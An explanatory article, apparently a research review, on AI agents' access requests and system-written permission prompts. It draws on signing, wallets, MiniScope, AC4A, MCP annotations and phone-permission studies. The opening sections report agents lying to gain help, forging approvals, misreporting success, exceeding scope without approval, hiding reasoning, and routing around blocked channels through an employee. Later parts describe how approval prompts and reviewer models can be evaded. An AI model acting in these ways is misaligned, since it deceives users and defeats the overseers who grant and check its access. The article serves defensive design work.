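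The transcripts were the same both times, so misreading them can't explain the difference. Some of the wrong answers were probably sincere. The model gave them 27.8% of the time even when the prompt mentioned no consequence, and judges sometimes counted an ethical refusal as obedience to a higher rule. Researchers could test access requests the same way, by varying whether a false reason would help the agent get approval.

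An agent can also get around a restriction without lying to the person who helps it. In another simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 believed that its company had published a misleading safety result. The system blocked its email to outside auditors, and it couldn't post in a channel shared with other companies. Claude then gave a hesitant employee the evidence, listed ways she could act and helped her word a post, while warning her about the risk to her job. Lynch and colleagues considered Claude's concern legitimate but objected to how it acted. The employee gave the agent a way to reach outsiders that its permissions didn't allow, and checking its statements for falsehoods would not have prevented this.

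### Newer models

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the security company Socket, describes outside tests in which Astra created fake identities during simulated attacks. Astra also sometimes asked for permission and then continued without human approval, but Socket doesn't report that Astra gave a false reason for the request.

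According to Transformer, Astra can also keep incriminating information out of its visible reasoning. If so, researchers can't rely on that reasoning to tell whether a false statement was deliberate.

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorized scope and one of how it reported its actions. Neither evaluation, as described, covers the reasons an agent gives when it asks for access. An agent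 that exceeds its scope without checking back gives no reason at all, and the second evaluation concerns honesty about what the model did rather than why it needed access.

### How many cases involve a request to a user?

| Case | Setting | False or misleading statement | Request to the agent's own user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Test | False reason for needing help with a CAPTCHA | No, to a hired worker |
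| Early Mythos Preview | Internal testing and use | Misleading margin of error; possibly a false reason for removing traces | No |
| Mythos 5 | Test with filters disabled | Fake identities used to seek approval | No, to an outside maintainer |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Simulation | False report of success; forged approval | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tests | Fake identities in simulated attacks | Asked for permission, with no false reason reported |
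| GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests | Deception, with worse results on reporting its actions | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Simulation | None reported to the employee who helped it | No request for access; it helped an employee post outside the company |

No agent in these cases lied to its own user to justify a request for access. GPT-4 and Mythos 5 came closest, since each lied to a person whose help or approval it needed.

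This doesn't show that agents never lie in access requests. Developers have mostly searched for broken limits and cover-ups, which can leave traces in logs. A false reason that worked would leave only a record of an approved request, so developers would have to compare the reason with what the agent knew at the time and what it did with the access. Many of the agents in these cases also acted without permission, so they didn't need to persuade anyone. Stronger sandboxes should make it harder to act without permission, but they may also give agents more incentive to lie, because asking the user would be the only way left to get access.

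## How could the system describe a request instead of the agent?

When a website requests a visitor's location, the browser writes the permission prompt. The prompt names the site and the kind of access, and has no space for the site's own text, so the site's owner can only explain the request elsewhere on the page.

Developers have slightly more control on phones, where they can add their own reason for the request, inside the dialog on an iPhone or on a separate screen on Android. But the system still writes the words that describe the access, as it does in browsers.

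This is possible because the list of permissions is short. Apple can write one sentence about the camera and use it for every app. But a coding agent can ask to run any command, so nobody can write the description in advance. Software would have to write each description from the command. Designers of digital signatures and cryptocurrency wallets have dealt with a similar problem for years, because their users also approve things they can't read.

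### What you see is what you sign

Someone who signs a digital document reads text on a screen, but the signature applies to a string of bits. "What you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) is the requirement that the two match. In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the phrase "intrinsically wrong" because a signer sees only one possible representation of the bits. The same file may look different in another program. They propose the more exact requirement that what the signer sees must mean the same as what anyone who later checks the signature sees, whatever computer or program either uses.

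Some signers don't see the document at all. *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture*, a thesis on Estonia's national ID card, calls this blind signing. In the browser signing it describes, the online service sends a hash, a short code computed from the document, and the signer's card signs the hash. The signer has to trust that the service computed the hash from the right document.

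A hardware wallet is a small device that holds the keys to someone's cryptocurrency and has its own screen. The computer it connects to may be infected, so the user shouldn't rely on that computer's description of a transaction. Ledger's *Clear-signing* (2022) describes one manufacturer's solution, in which a secure chip inside the device decodes the transaction and the device's screen shows a summary. According to Ledger's *Clear Signing overview*, the summary covers what the transaction does, who receives what, and how much.

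The wallet can describe a transaction only if someone has written a descriptor, a file with instructions for reading a particular blockchain program's transactions. Without one, Ledger's device falls back to blind signing, and the user has to approve unreadable data or cancel the transaction.

European payment rules require the code that authorizes a remote payment to be tied to the amount and the payee, as *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains. The payer must see both, and a change to either must invalidate the code. Otherwise, a payer could approve one payment and end up making another.

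### Consent Integrity

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, applies these ideas to agents. Outsiders who gain influence over an agent can make it describe a harmful action as a harmless one, and a user who sees only the agent's summary can't tell. Weng's proposed remedy is a property called Consent Integrity. A system has it if every consequential action meets four conditions:

- **Truthful rendering.** The approver sees a description that trusted software computed from the action itself and not from the agent's account of it.
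- **Faithfulness.** The description includes every fact that matters for security: network connections and their destinations, running downloaded code, reading passwords or keys, irreversible deletion, gaining higher privileges, and writing outside the project.
- **Trusted path.** The description and the approver's answer travel over a channel that the agent can't write to, cover up or answer by itself.
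- **Binding to execution.** The approval is valid only for the exact action the approver saw.

The install example shows why a system needs all four. Without truthful rendering, the user would read the agent's claim that "Nothing else will change." Without faithfulness, the system might name the package correctly but leave out that the installer runs scripts. Without a trusted path, the agent could draw its own text over the prompt or press "approve" itself. Without binding, the user could approve the test package and get a different one.

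Agents are harder to handle than wallets in two ways. First, a wallet protects the user from the computer it connects to, but the untrusted component here is the agent, which normally writes the explanation. Second, a cryptocurrency transaction is understandable after a little decoding because it consists of things like amounts and recipients. But an agent's action may be a low-level operation, such as starting a program, and a program's name doesn't reveal everything it will do.

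### Why some actions remain unexplained

No analyzer can meet the faithfulness condition for every action. Weng's main example is a compiled program, which consists of machine instructions instead of readable source code. Even readable code may download its next instructions only when it runs. It is also mathematically impossible for any general method to predict the behavior of every possible program. An analyzer can still avoid mistakes if it is allowed to return "unknown."

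Weng therefore defines a weaker guarantee that depends on the analyzer. The other three conditions stay the same, but faithfulness now requires the system to report every security-relevant fact that its analyzer can reliably extract, and to mark as uninspectable or high-risk anything the analyzer can't classify. The goal is to prevent silent approval bypasses, in which a security-relevant action runs without the system describing the danger or flagging the action.

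This is similar to blind signing on a wallet, except that the system has to tell the user it couldn't read the action. That guarantee is easy to satisfy, because an analyzer that understood nothing could meet it by marking every action uninspectable. To be useful, a system also has to explain most of the actions it shows, so the results depend heavily on how often the prototype marked actions uninspectable.

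### From the agent's action to the prompt

The mediator is the software that stands between the agent and the machine. In Weng's design it handles each action in the order below.

| Step | What the mediator does | In the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | Stops every command, network connection, file write and tool call before it takes effect | Assumed |
| Decode | Removes filler, undoes any encoding and extracts the security-relevant facts | Built |
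| Read scripts | Opens any local script that the command would run and analyzes it too | Built |
| Track files | Checks whether the agent wrote a file, built it or downloaded it | Built |
| Sort | Lets actions it has cleared as harmless run, and sends the rest to the approver | Built |
| Show and ask | Displays its own description and collects the answer | Text built; protected channel assumed |
| Bind | Computes a hash of the approved action and refuses to run any other | Built |

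Reading scripts and tracking files both reduce the number of prompts. If an agent writes a short script and then runs it, the mediator has already analyzed the script when the agent wrote it and can reuse the verdict. If the file came from the internet, the mediator describes the action as running downloaded code. The tracking is approximate. When a build tool assembles a program from other people's packages, the mediator treats the program as trusted because the tool is trusted, without examining each package. This is a weakness for requests like the one in the install example, where the main uncertainty is other people's code.

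The agent's own explanation can still appear, but only with a label marking it as untrusted.

Accurate descriptions protect the user only if both assumed parts work. An agent that can bypass the mediator can act without its actions being described, and one that can answer the prompt can approve its own requests. Weng expects a finished product to enforce interception with the operating system's sandboxing features. The prototype is about 500 lines of code, and Weng tested it on commands from catalogs and a simple stand-in for a hostile agent, not on a commercial product.

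### A gateway and a phone

Kodathala and colleagues built a version of the protected channel that Weng assumed. Their gateway runs on a separate machine that the agent can't control. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway converts the call into a standard record and uses that record to write an approval card, which appears on the user's phone. The user approves with a passkey, a cryptographic key held on the phone, which signs a code tied to that exact record. The gateway then runs its own stored copy of the call, so the agent can't change the call after the user approves it.

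A proof in Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, shows that the gateway runs only what the user approved, and only once per approval. The full proof that the user agreed to the action depends on three assumptions: the user decides from the trusted parts of the card, the page that displays the card is trustworthy, and only the user's own device can register the first passkey. The system differs from a hardware wallet on the second assumption because the phone's key signs the code without displaying what it stands for, while the wallet's chip decodes the transaction itself.

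The gateway also has less to decode than Weng's mediator. It works best with tools that have a fixed set of inputs, such as an email tool with recipients, a subject and a message. The developer declares these inputs in advance, so the card can list every recipient. If a tool has no such declaration, the gateway always asks the user and notes on the card that the declaration is missing. Most coding agents rely heavily on general commands, which is where Weng's decoding problem arises.

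Kodathala and colleagues tested the card on 15 language models acting as approvers. The models caught 30% of harmful requests when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the gateway's card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. No people took part, so these figures don't predict how a tired programmer would respond. In the same experiments, using a separate phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted prompt on the agent's own machine.

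Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software frameworks for building agents and found that they generally leave the approval screen to whoever builds the product, so developers can't rely on the framework to describe the request. In four of the eight approval mechanisms where they could measure binding, the action could still change after approval.

### What Weng's prototype caught and missed

Weng ran the analyzer on two public collections that other people had written. GTFOBins catalogs ways to misuse ordinary programs on Unix systems, the family that includes Linux and macOS, and it yielded 1,330 commands. The other collection, tldr-pages, gives examples of normal use and yielded 28,798 commands. The prototype flagged 90.0% of the misuse commands and let 10.0% through silently. It marked 87.0% of the ordinary commands uninspectable. Weng's counts also allow a fuller comparison:

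| Result | Misuse commands | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt that says the action is uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype prompted on 95.9% of ordinary commands, compared with 90.0% for misuse, so a prompt by itself was no sign of danger. The uninspectable label was no sign of danger either, since it appeared more often on ordinary commands than on misuse. Only the prompts that named a danger were more common for misuse, by a factor of about three. This factor is rough because the two collections cover different mixtures of programs. Some ordinary commands, such as those that delete files, also deserve a warning.

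Both headline figures come largely from one design choice, a trust list of tools that the mediator allows to run without a prompt if it finds nothing dangerous in the command. All 133 misuse commands that passed silently used a tool on the list. Most of the uninspectable ordinary commands got that label only because their tool wasn't on the list, and these made up 83.4% of all ordinary commands.

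When a developer adds a popular tool to the list, users see fewer pointless prompts, but any misuse of that tool that the analyzer misses will run without a prompt. Removing the tool reverses both effects. Better analysis can ease the trade-off. When Weng extended the prototype to recognize more writes outside the project and more ways of reading passwords, silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. But Weng concludes that a mediator that only examines commands from outside can't avoid the trade-off, and suggests tracking what programs do as they run.

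The 133 silent passes varied in seriousness. In 85, the command wrote to a temporary folder that the analyzer didn't count as outside the project. Another 19 wrote files inside the project that could do harm only if a later step used them, and 8 were harmless basic operations. The remaining 21 were real failures to recognize what a trusted tool could do.

The figure for ordinary commands probably overstates how often a programmer would see an unexplained prompt. The collection has four or five examples for each of 6,503 tools, regardless of how often people use them, while most programmers use the same small set of tools repeatedly. A trust list covering that set would prevent many more prompts than these figures indicate. Testing the mediator on logs of real agent sessions would show how many.

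The outside collections are a much better guide than the 22 attack cases Weng wrote. None of those cases passed silently, but an earlier version of the prototype also scored perfectly on its own test set while missing common misuse of trusted tools.

### An action is not a grant

Weng's mediator describes one action at a time, which isn't enough when the user grants a standing permission. *CreepScope* (2026), which studies the access agents keep after using it, states that "pointwise authorization and lifecycle least privilege are different properties." An agent can have approval for every action it takes and still hold far more access than it needs.

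Phone permission dialogs, by contrast, describe what the app will be able to access, such as the camera, but not what it is about to do, such as take a particular photograph. A user deciding on an agent's request needs both descriptions.

A permission's reach can be easier to describe than an action, because the software only has to list what the permission allows, not predict what the agent will do. Many online services already publish what their permissions allow.

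### Finding the smallest sufficient permission

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) computes reach from OAuth, the standard that lets people connect an app to their Google or Slack account without giving it their password. Each OAuth permission, called a scope, allows a fixed list of operations. One scope might let an app read email, and another might also let it send and delete email.

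MiniScope first arranges a service's scopes in a hierarchy. Scope A goes below scope B if B allows everything A allows. Before the agent starts a task, it submits a plan listing the operations it intends to use. MiniScope then looks for the set of scopes that allows every operation in the plan and has the lowest total when the number of operations each scope allows is added up.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately doesn't always give the best answer. Suppose a task needs operations 1 and 2. Scope P allows operation 1 and four others, and scope Q allows operation 2 and five others. Scope R allows both operations and six others. The narrowest choice for operation 1 is P and for operation 2 is Q, at a total cost of 5 + 6 = 11. R alone costs 8. To find such solutions, MiniScope treats each scope as a yes-or-no choice:

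minimize the sum of cost(s) × x(s) over all scopes s,

where x(s) is 1 if the set includes scope s and 0 if it doesn't. For every operation in the plan, the set must include at least one scope that allows it. Overlapping scopes are common in practice. In Google Calendar, more than one branch of the hierarchy can authorize 24 of the 37 operations.

When the agent needs new access, MiniScope shows the user a prompt with the service's own short description of each scope and none of the agent's wording. The user can allow the access once, for the session or always, or can refuse it. MiniScope then checks every operation and blocks any that the user's grant doesn't cover.

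Zhu and colleagues also asked language models to choose the smallest sufficient permissions for the same plans. Proprietary models found the best answer 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But the solver doesn't need a language model, and it added only 1% to 6% to the running time.

The solver also found misleading descriptions in real products. In late 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail connection asked for permissions that covered 50 operations when 32 were enough, and its Google Calendar connection asked for permissions that covered 12 when 5 were enough. The interface advertised read-only features, but the permissions allowed ChatGPT to change and delete emails and calendar events. Claude's Google Drive connection was also described as read-only, but it included an optional permission to change and delete files. Comparing the companies'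 own descriptions with the published permissions was enough to show that the descriptions understated the access.

MiniScope finds the least access the agent's plan requires, which may be more than the user's task requires. If an agent adds an unnecessary deletion to its plan, the smallest sufficient set of permissions will include permission to delete. The user may notice that a request to read email has turned into a request to delete it, but MiniScope can't detect that the deletion is unnecessary.

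Counting operations can also be a poor measure of a permission's reach. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading public events allows more operations than the scope for reading events in general, so MiniScope ranks the public one as broader, which is backwards for someone worried about privacy. A permission's reach depends on which data it covers and what the agent can do with that data.

### Describing which data a permission covers

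In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), each permission combines an action with the resource it applies to, such as reading a calendar's data for July 2026. Each application divides its data into a hierarchy of resource types. A calendar might use years, months and days, so that permission for 2026 includes July 2026, which includes July 4.

When an agent tries to do something, AC4A intercepts the attempt and gets the list of permissions it requires from the application. It then subtracts the permissions the user has already granted. If nothing remains, the agent can proceed. For example, if an agent tries to read data for June and July but has permission only for June, AC4A blocks the attempt because July remains. Its dashboard shows the user exactly which permission was missing, so the user can easily grant July without granting the whole year.

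AC4A can also turn a permission into a plain sentence. One permission in the paper allows "reading the last 5 transactions across all credit cards." This shows the user both the operation and its limits, which a typical request for "access to your transactions" would not.

The application has to supply the information behind such a sentence, and AC4A can't check it. A calendar application might report that an operation reads only January when it also reads the first half of February. AC4A would then show the user "January" but let the agent read the February data too. Developers can also choose to be imprecise. For a request covering January 1 to February 15, one application might ask for those 46 days, while another might round up to two full months, which makes the prompt simpler but grants more access.

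Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a simple game and a flight-booking task. This shows that it can work, but not how much effort it would take to describe hundreds of real applications. Michael and Roesner rate AC4A as one of the two proposals closest to combining little work for the user, formal rules and predictable enforcement. They don't consider its enforcement fully predictable because each application supplies its own checking code, which could use AI. They also point out that none of the 21 systems they surveyed, including MiniScope and AC4A, has a formal proof that its enforcement code is correct.

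### When no grant is the smallest

MiniScope always returns an answer, but which grant is "smallest" can depend on what one counts. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. For each of several thousand tasks generated from those tables, Xu looked for grants that allowed the whole task when no grant with a strictly smaller reach would. If only one such grant exists, it is the clear minimum.

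There were two or more for 3.2% of tasks built from Google's own groupings and about 30% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, which gives software access to services such as Outlook and Teams. The tasks weren't taken from logs of real agents' work, so agents may encounter the problem more or less often.

In one case, an agent needs to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Two grants would do.

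| | BigQuery permission | Read-only cloud permission |
|---|---|---|
| Operations allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Operations that change something | 144 | 61 |

The BigQuery permission gives access to less but allows more changes. A company worried about leaks might prefer it, while one worried about damage might prefer the "read-only" one. By Xu's count, even the "read-only" permission covers 61 operations that change something, so its name is not a safe description either. MiniScope counts operations, so it would choose the BigQuery permission, and the user would never learn that there was an alternative.

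A simple risk rating would hide such differences. Microsoft rates its permissions on a four-level scale. For one task, an agent could use either of two permissions, and Microsoft gives both its highest rating, even though one reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses through which software uses a service) and the other reaches 11. Xu recommends that the prompt show approvers the alternatives, so that the person responsible makes the choice. This is sensible when there are two options and the differences are easy to state. But it would burden a user who already faces dozens of prompts a day, so a company might do better to decide once which kind of risk it prefers.

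### Both descriptions for the install example

A command on the user's own machine doesn't come with a published table of operations. Its reach depends on the sandbox settings instead.

The system could start by sorting commands into broad categories. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that classes each tool as reading, writing or executing. It sets an upper limit on the agent's authority for the whole task before any text from the project can influence that limit. Running an install command would count as executing, as would running almost any other program. These categories are useful for enforcing a limit but give the user very little information.

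A good system-written description would have to be more specific. Suppose that approving the install request means running the command outside the sandbox, as in Codex's design of December 2025, and that the user can also choose "don't ask again." The system could show this text:

| | System-written description | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| The action | "Downloads one test package, and any packages it depends on, and adds them to this project. These packages may run scripts during installation. This system has not inspected the scripts." | The command and a descriptor for the installer |
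| Reach if the user approves once | "Until the command finishes, it and any program it starts can connect to any internet address and can read or change any file that you can." | The sandbox settings |
| Reach if the user chooses "don't ask again" | "The agent can install any package in this project, now and in future sessions, with the same access and without asking you." | The saved rule |

The agent's version was two short sentences, ending with "Nothing else will change." The system's text is longer, but software can derive every sentence in it from the command, the settings or known facts about the installer. Somebody still has to write the installer's descriptor, as with each kind of transaction on a hardware wallet. Without that descriptor, the description of the action might shrink to "Runs a program that this system cannot inspect." The two descriptions of reach would stay the same,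 since they don't depend on understanding the installer.

Once the system can describe what a command would be able to access, it can also offer to grant less access. If the sandbox can limit the command to the package registry and the project folder, the text for a single approval would read, "Until the command finishes, it and any program it starts can connect to the package registry and change files in this project." An installation script could still run, but it could no longer change the user's other files or connect to addresses outside the registry. The description of the action is the same under both grants, so a user who saw only that description would have no reason to prefer the safer grant.

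## What do system-written descriptions miss?

The system's text for the install request is accurate, but the user may not understand it. Weng writes that the mediator "guarantees fidelity of presentation, not comprehension," and leaves comprehension to future work. Researchers who study phones have tested comprehension directly, because Google and Apple have written permission text for many millions of people.

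### Accurate text that people misread

In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions on the last screen before installation. Each permission had a short label under a large category heading, and users could tap it for a longer explanation. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied this text in an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25 people using their own phones. In both studies, only about 17% looked at the permissions when installing an app.

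Each respondent also answered questions about what three permissions let an app do. Only 2.6% got all three completely right, although 53% of the answers included at least one correct choice. Of the permissions tested, "Full Internet access" was the closest to the install request. About 41% knew that it let an app send information to the app's own server, but only 11% chose both correct uses and no wrong ones. A third said they didn't know.

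People did better in the laboratory, where they explained the permissions of an app they already used. Of the 22 whose app had internet access, 68% explained that permission correctly. So most users probably have some idea what "network access" means, but many won't work out what a program could do with it.

Simple headings caused some of the mistakes. Android put the permission to call phone numbers under "Services that cost you money," and 32% thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card. Only 35% knew it let the app make calls.

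People also had trouble working out what a permission did not allow. Felt and colleagues asked the laboratory participants whether their app could send text messages without their knowledge, and only 9 of 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. Two thought that internet access would let the app send texts. To rule this out, they would have needed to know that Android had a separate permission for sending texts. A description of a grant may therefore need to list what the grant does not allow as well as what it does.

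Android later switched to shorter permission requests that appear while people are using an app. In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed 359 people four permission dialogs each and asked what granting each permission would let the app do. Only 6.1% answered everything correctly.

| Permission | Android's wording | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | "take pictures and record videos" | 37% thought the app could also read existing pictures and videos |
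| Call log | "access your phone call logs" | 39% thought it could read their contacts |
| Phone | "make and manage phone calls" | 76% didn't know it could read the phone's unique ID, which can be used for tracking |
| Contacts | "access your contacts" | 76% didn't know it could read their Google account's email address |

The camera figure includes iPhone users, who saw slightly different wording. The last two mistakes are more dangerous because people gave away more than they realized. The first two could make people refuse harmless requests. Felt and colleagues suggest that they also discourage people from reading prompts, because someone who believes every app gets dangerous access has little reason to read the next one.

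People tended to understand narrow permissions better, though the pattern across all the permissions had exceptions and was not statistically significant. On Android, 80.5% got the location question completely right, but only 10.3% did for the phone permission, which combines at least five separate abilities. If the pattern holds for agents, permission to run a command outside the sandbox should be particularly hard to understand, because it combines nearly everything the user can do on the machine.

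### Testing descriptions on users

Developers can test their descriptions before release. A change to the iPhone's location prompt suggests how much wording can help. Apple added the button "Allow only while in use" in 2017. In Shen and colleagues' study, 83% of iPhone participants understood that "Always allow" let an app read their location in the background. In a 2013 study, before the button existed, only 17% of people knew that apps in the background could have the same access as the app on the screen. The studies used different people and questions, so the button may not explain the whole difference, but seeing a narrower option plausibly helps people notice how broad the other one is.

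Shen and colleagues also tested extra system messages on 1,200 people, who decided on three requests from imaginary apps and then decided again after seeing a message. In one scenario, a restaurant app requested access to their contacts. Among Android users who had allowed this, 46% changed their minds when told that the app would read their contacts even when they weren't using it.

But people may change their minds without understanding the request any better. In the same scenario, 62% of those who had allowed access changed their minds when told the app was rated 2.1 in the app store. A poor rating may be a reason to avoid an app, but it gives no information about the permission. Asking everyone twice may also have suggested that the message was supposed to matter. Developers testing a description should therefore measure what people think they are allowing as well as how often they approve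 the request.

The second survey also compared people who understood each of its three permissions with people who misunderstood them. In most comparisons, those who understood a permission were less willing to grant it. For example, 56% of iPhone users who understood calendar access allowed it for a ride-sharing app, compared with 66% of those who misunderstood it. Only three of the six differences were statistically significant, and they may exist because careful people both read more closely and refuse more often.

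Evidence about agents is weaker. Kodathala and colleagues tested their approval card on language models, not people. Salerno and colleagues found that 73% of 115 practitioners believed they fully understood their agents' behavior, but the survey didn't test that understanding. Almost half of the 18 people interviewed described only partial understanding or none. In the same survey, 32% said they check which file a request names, and 25% said they focus on the command or title. A description of what the grant gives access to should therefore appear near those details.

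Felt and colleagues recommend describing risks instead of resources, such as replacing "full Internet access" with "use your data plan." This can go wrong when the description names a minor risk and omits a larger one. Their example warns about a phone bill but not about an app sending someone's data away, which is a much bigger worry. For the install request, a better description would be "A program in this package could read your files and send them to any internet address." A developer could test this sentence by showing it to people and asking whether a script could read a document outside the project, whether it could send the document elsewhere, and whether the access ends when the command does. If many people answer any of these questions wrong, the developer should rewrite the description.

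### Why does the task need it?

A user who fully understands the system's description of an install request still doesn't know why the agent is requesting the package. Practitioners say they care whether a request fits the task, so many of them would want to know the reason.

A user who saw only the system's text would have to ask whether the test needs this package or whether something already installed would do. They might also ask whether the project's developers chose the package or the agent picked it from several with similar names. They might not want a new dependency at all, even if it is the quickest way to make the test pass.

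Software could help answer some of these questions without relying on the agent. It could report that the last test run failed with an error naming this package, or that the project's list of dependencies includes it. Either fact would make the request look more reasonable, but neither would show that this is the best fix.

Codex goes a little further when a reviewing model handles approvals. According to OpenAI, the app can show the model's assessment of how risky a request is and how far the user has authorized it. The authorization assessment gives the user some indication of whether the request fits what they wanted, but it is a model's judgment, and the user usually knows better.

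Designers can instead show the agent's stated purpose separately from the facts. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user meant it to do. For the install request, the prompt could first list the command and what it can access, then show "The agent says it needs this to run the failing test" in a separate box. A user could then notice that the purpose involves one package while the access covers every file on the machine.

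Putting the two texts in different places may not be enough. On iPhones, the developer's reason appears below the system's own sentence, but 54.7% of Shen and colleagues' iPhone participants did not know that developers write it. Some interviewees thought developers couldn't have written it because the explanations looked the same in every app. The box for an agent's reason should therefore look different from the system's text and carry a label like Adom's. Salerno and colleagues did not test such a layout, so user testing is needed to find out whether it would prevent the confusion.

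### When the tool's maker supplies the description

When an agent uses an outside tool, such as one that searches a company's email, the system may be unable to inspect the tool's code, in which case it has to rely on the maker's description. Many agents connect to such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. In MCP, a program called a server offers the tools, and the application running the agent, called the client, makes them available to the model.

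The server supplies each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and can add annotations. Four of these are yes-or-no hints about whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes can be destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it interacts with anything outside a closed system.

The July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's developer reference, *Class ToolAnnotations*, extends the warning to a tool's title. The maintainers explain in a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that annotations can't be taken on trust because a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway.

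That leaves the client to decide which servers to trust. According to the maintainers, most clients trust any server the user installs. A user who installs a server to search email may not realize that the client will accept whatever the server's maker declares about every tool it offers.

The maintainers also reported in March that no client showed annotations in its approval prompts. The annotations mainly affect whether a prompt appears. If a client skips the prompt for tools marked read-only, the user never sees a description to question when a tool is falsely marked.

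Codex treats one annotation more cautiously. If a tool is annotated as potentially destructive, Codex always asks for approval, even if the tool is also annotated as read-only. This makes sense because trusting a false read-only label could lead to deleted files, which is much worse than one unnecessary prompt. But this rule doesn't help when the tool's maker omits the warning. Under the specification, clients should assume the worst about a tool with no annotations, though the maintainers say that clients differ in how strictly they do so.

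An honest developer can still write a false annotation. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) reports that app developers sometimes requested several permissions because they were confused about what each one covered. A tool's developer could likewise misunderstand what the tool can do, especially if it uses other people's code.

Even a correct annotation describes only one tool. Searching email may be harmless by itself, but an agent that can also read web pages and send messages could follow an instruction on a page and send private emails to a stranger. The MCP maintainers note that this risk depends on the whole session, because people combine tools from several servers. To warn the user, the client would have to check the new tool together with everything the agent can already use.

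Proposed permission systems differ on whether to trust the makers of tools. In Michael and Roesner's survey, six of the 21 systems treat outside tools as possible adversaries, while others, including MiniScope and AC4A, explicitly trust the companies that provide them. MiniScope's prompt would therefore repeat any mistake in a service's descriptions.

### Having a second model explain the command

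Many users can't read a shell command, and a list of file paths and internet addresses won't help them much. A developer could have a second model translate the command into plain language. This model wouldn't have to finish the agent's task, so it should have less incentive than the agent to make the request sound safe. But it could still misunderstand the command or leave out something important.

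Weng cites an independent test of the model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode. The model missed a substantial share of risky actions, particularly when the limits of the task were unclear. The test measured decisions to allow or block actions, not written summaries, but a model that fails to recognize a danger when its job is to look for one probably won't mention it in a summary either.

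Errors in a summary are also hard for software to catch. When Codex's reviewing model crashes or returns an answer the software can't read, Codex refuses the action. A well-written summary that omits an upload causes no such failure, so the prompt appears as usual and the user has no sign that something is missing.

Developers could measure omissions by giving the model commands with known effects and counting the summaries that leave out an important one. The six kinds of fact that Weng's mediator must report, such as irreversible deletion or reading passwords, would be a good checklist. Developers should count omissions separately from clumsy or imprecise wording, because omissions are more likely to lead someone to approve a dangerous command. Meanwhile, the prompt can show the summary next to the facts software extracted from the command, so the user doesn't depend on the summary alone.

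### Making the description true

Consider two sentences that a system might show for the install request:

- "This command will connect only to the package registry."
- "This command can connect only to the package registry."

The sentence with "will" predicts what the installer and every package script will do, so the system would have to analyze all that code to write it. The sentence with "can" describes a limit that the sandbox enforces. It remains true even if a script tries to connect somewhere else, because the sandbox blocks the connection.

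The MCP maintainers similarly distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. They recommend network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data.

Codex already has much of what system-written descriptions require. On a user's own machine, the operating system enforces its limits on file access, and an optional feature restricts network connections to a list of permitted sites. These network rules also cover scripts and programs that a command starts. Software could turn these limits into a short description of what the command can reach.

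The sandbox's limit is the best response to the problems with system-written descriptions because it protects users even if they misunderstand the text or never read it. Careful wording helps only people who pay attention, which only about 17% of Felt and colleagues' participants did, and showing the purpose separately helps only people who compare it with the facts. The limit would also work for the many commands that Weng's prototype marked uninspectable, because the sandbox can enforce it without analyzing the program.

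Users should also find narrow limits easier to understand and more acceptable. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 81.3% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant a request when its scope was clearly limited.

The software has to describe the limits actually in force. In Codex, a prompt that said "Can change files in this project" would be slightly wrong, because commands can normally also change files in temporary folders but can't change Git's own folder inside the project. A mistake about the network could be much worse. If network access is on but the optional feature that enforces the list of permitted sites is off, commands can connect anywhere. Software that copied the list into the prompt would then describe a restriction that didn't exist.

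The description is also only as reliable as the enforcement of the limits it states. Codex checks that a permitted site's name doesn't lead to a private network address, but OpenAI calls this check "best-effort" and recommends stronger network controls for people who expect attacks on the naming system. A limit on destinations also doesn't control what a command sends to a permitted site or stop a package script from damaging the project's own files.

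When a tool runs on someone else's server, a sandbox on the user's machine can limit what leaves the machine but not what the server does afterward. The MCP specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before sending them, so users can see what they are about to share. Any further protection has to come from limits that the service enforces.

### What narrower limits cost

Suppose the user lets the installer connect only to the package registry, but one package needs a compiled component from another site. The sandbox blocks the download and the installation fails. The agent then has to ask for access to the second site, and perhaps a third. The user could approve each one, but every request would interrupt them again.

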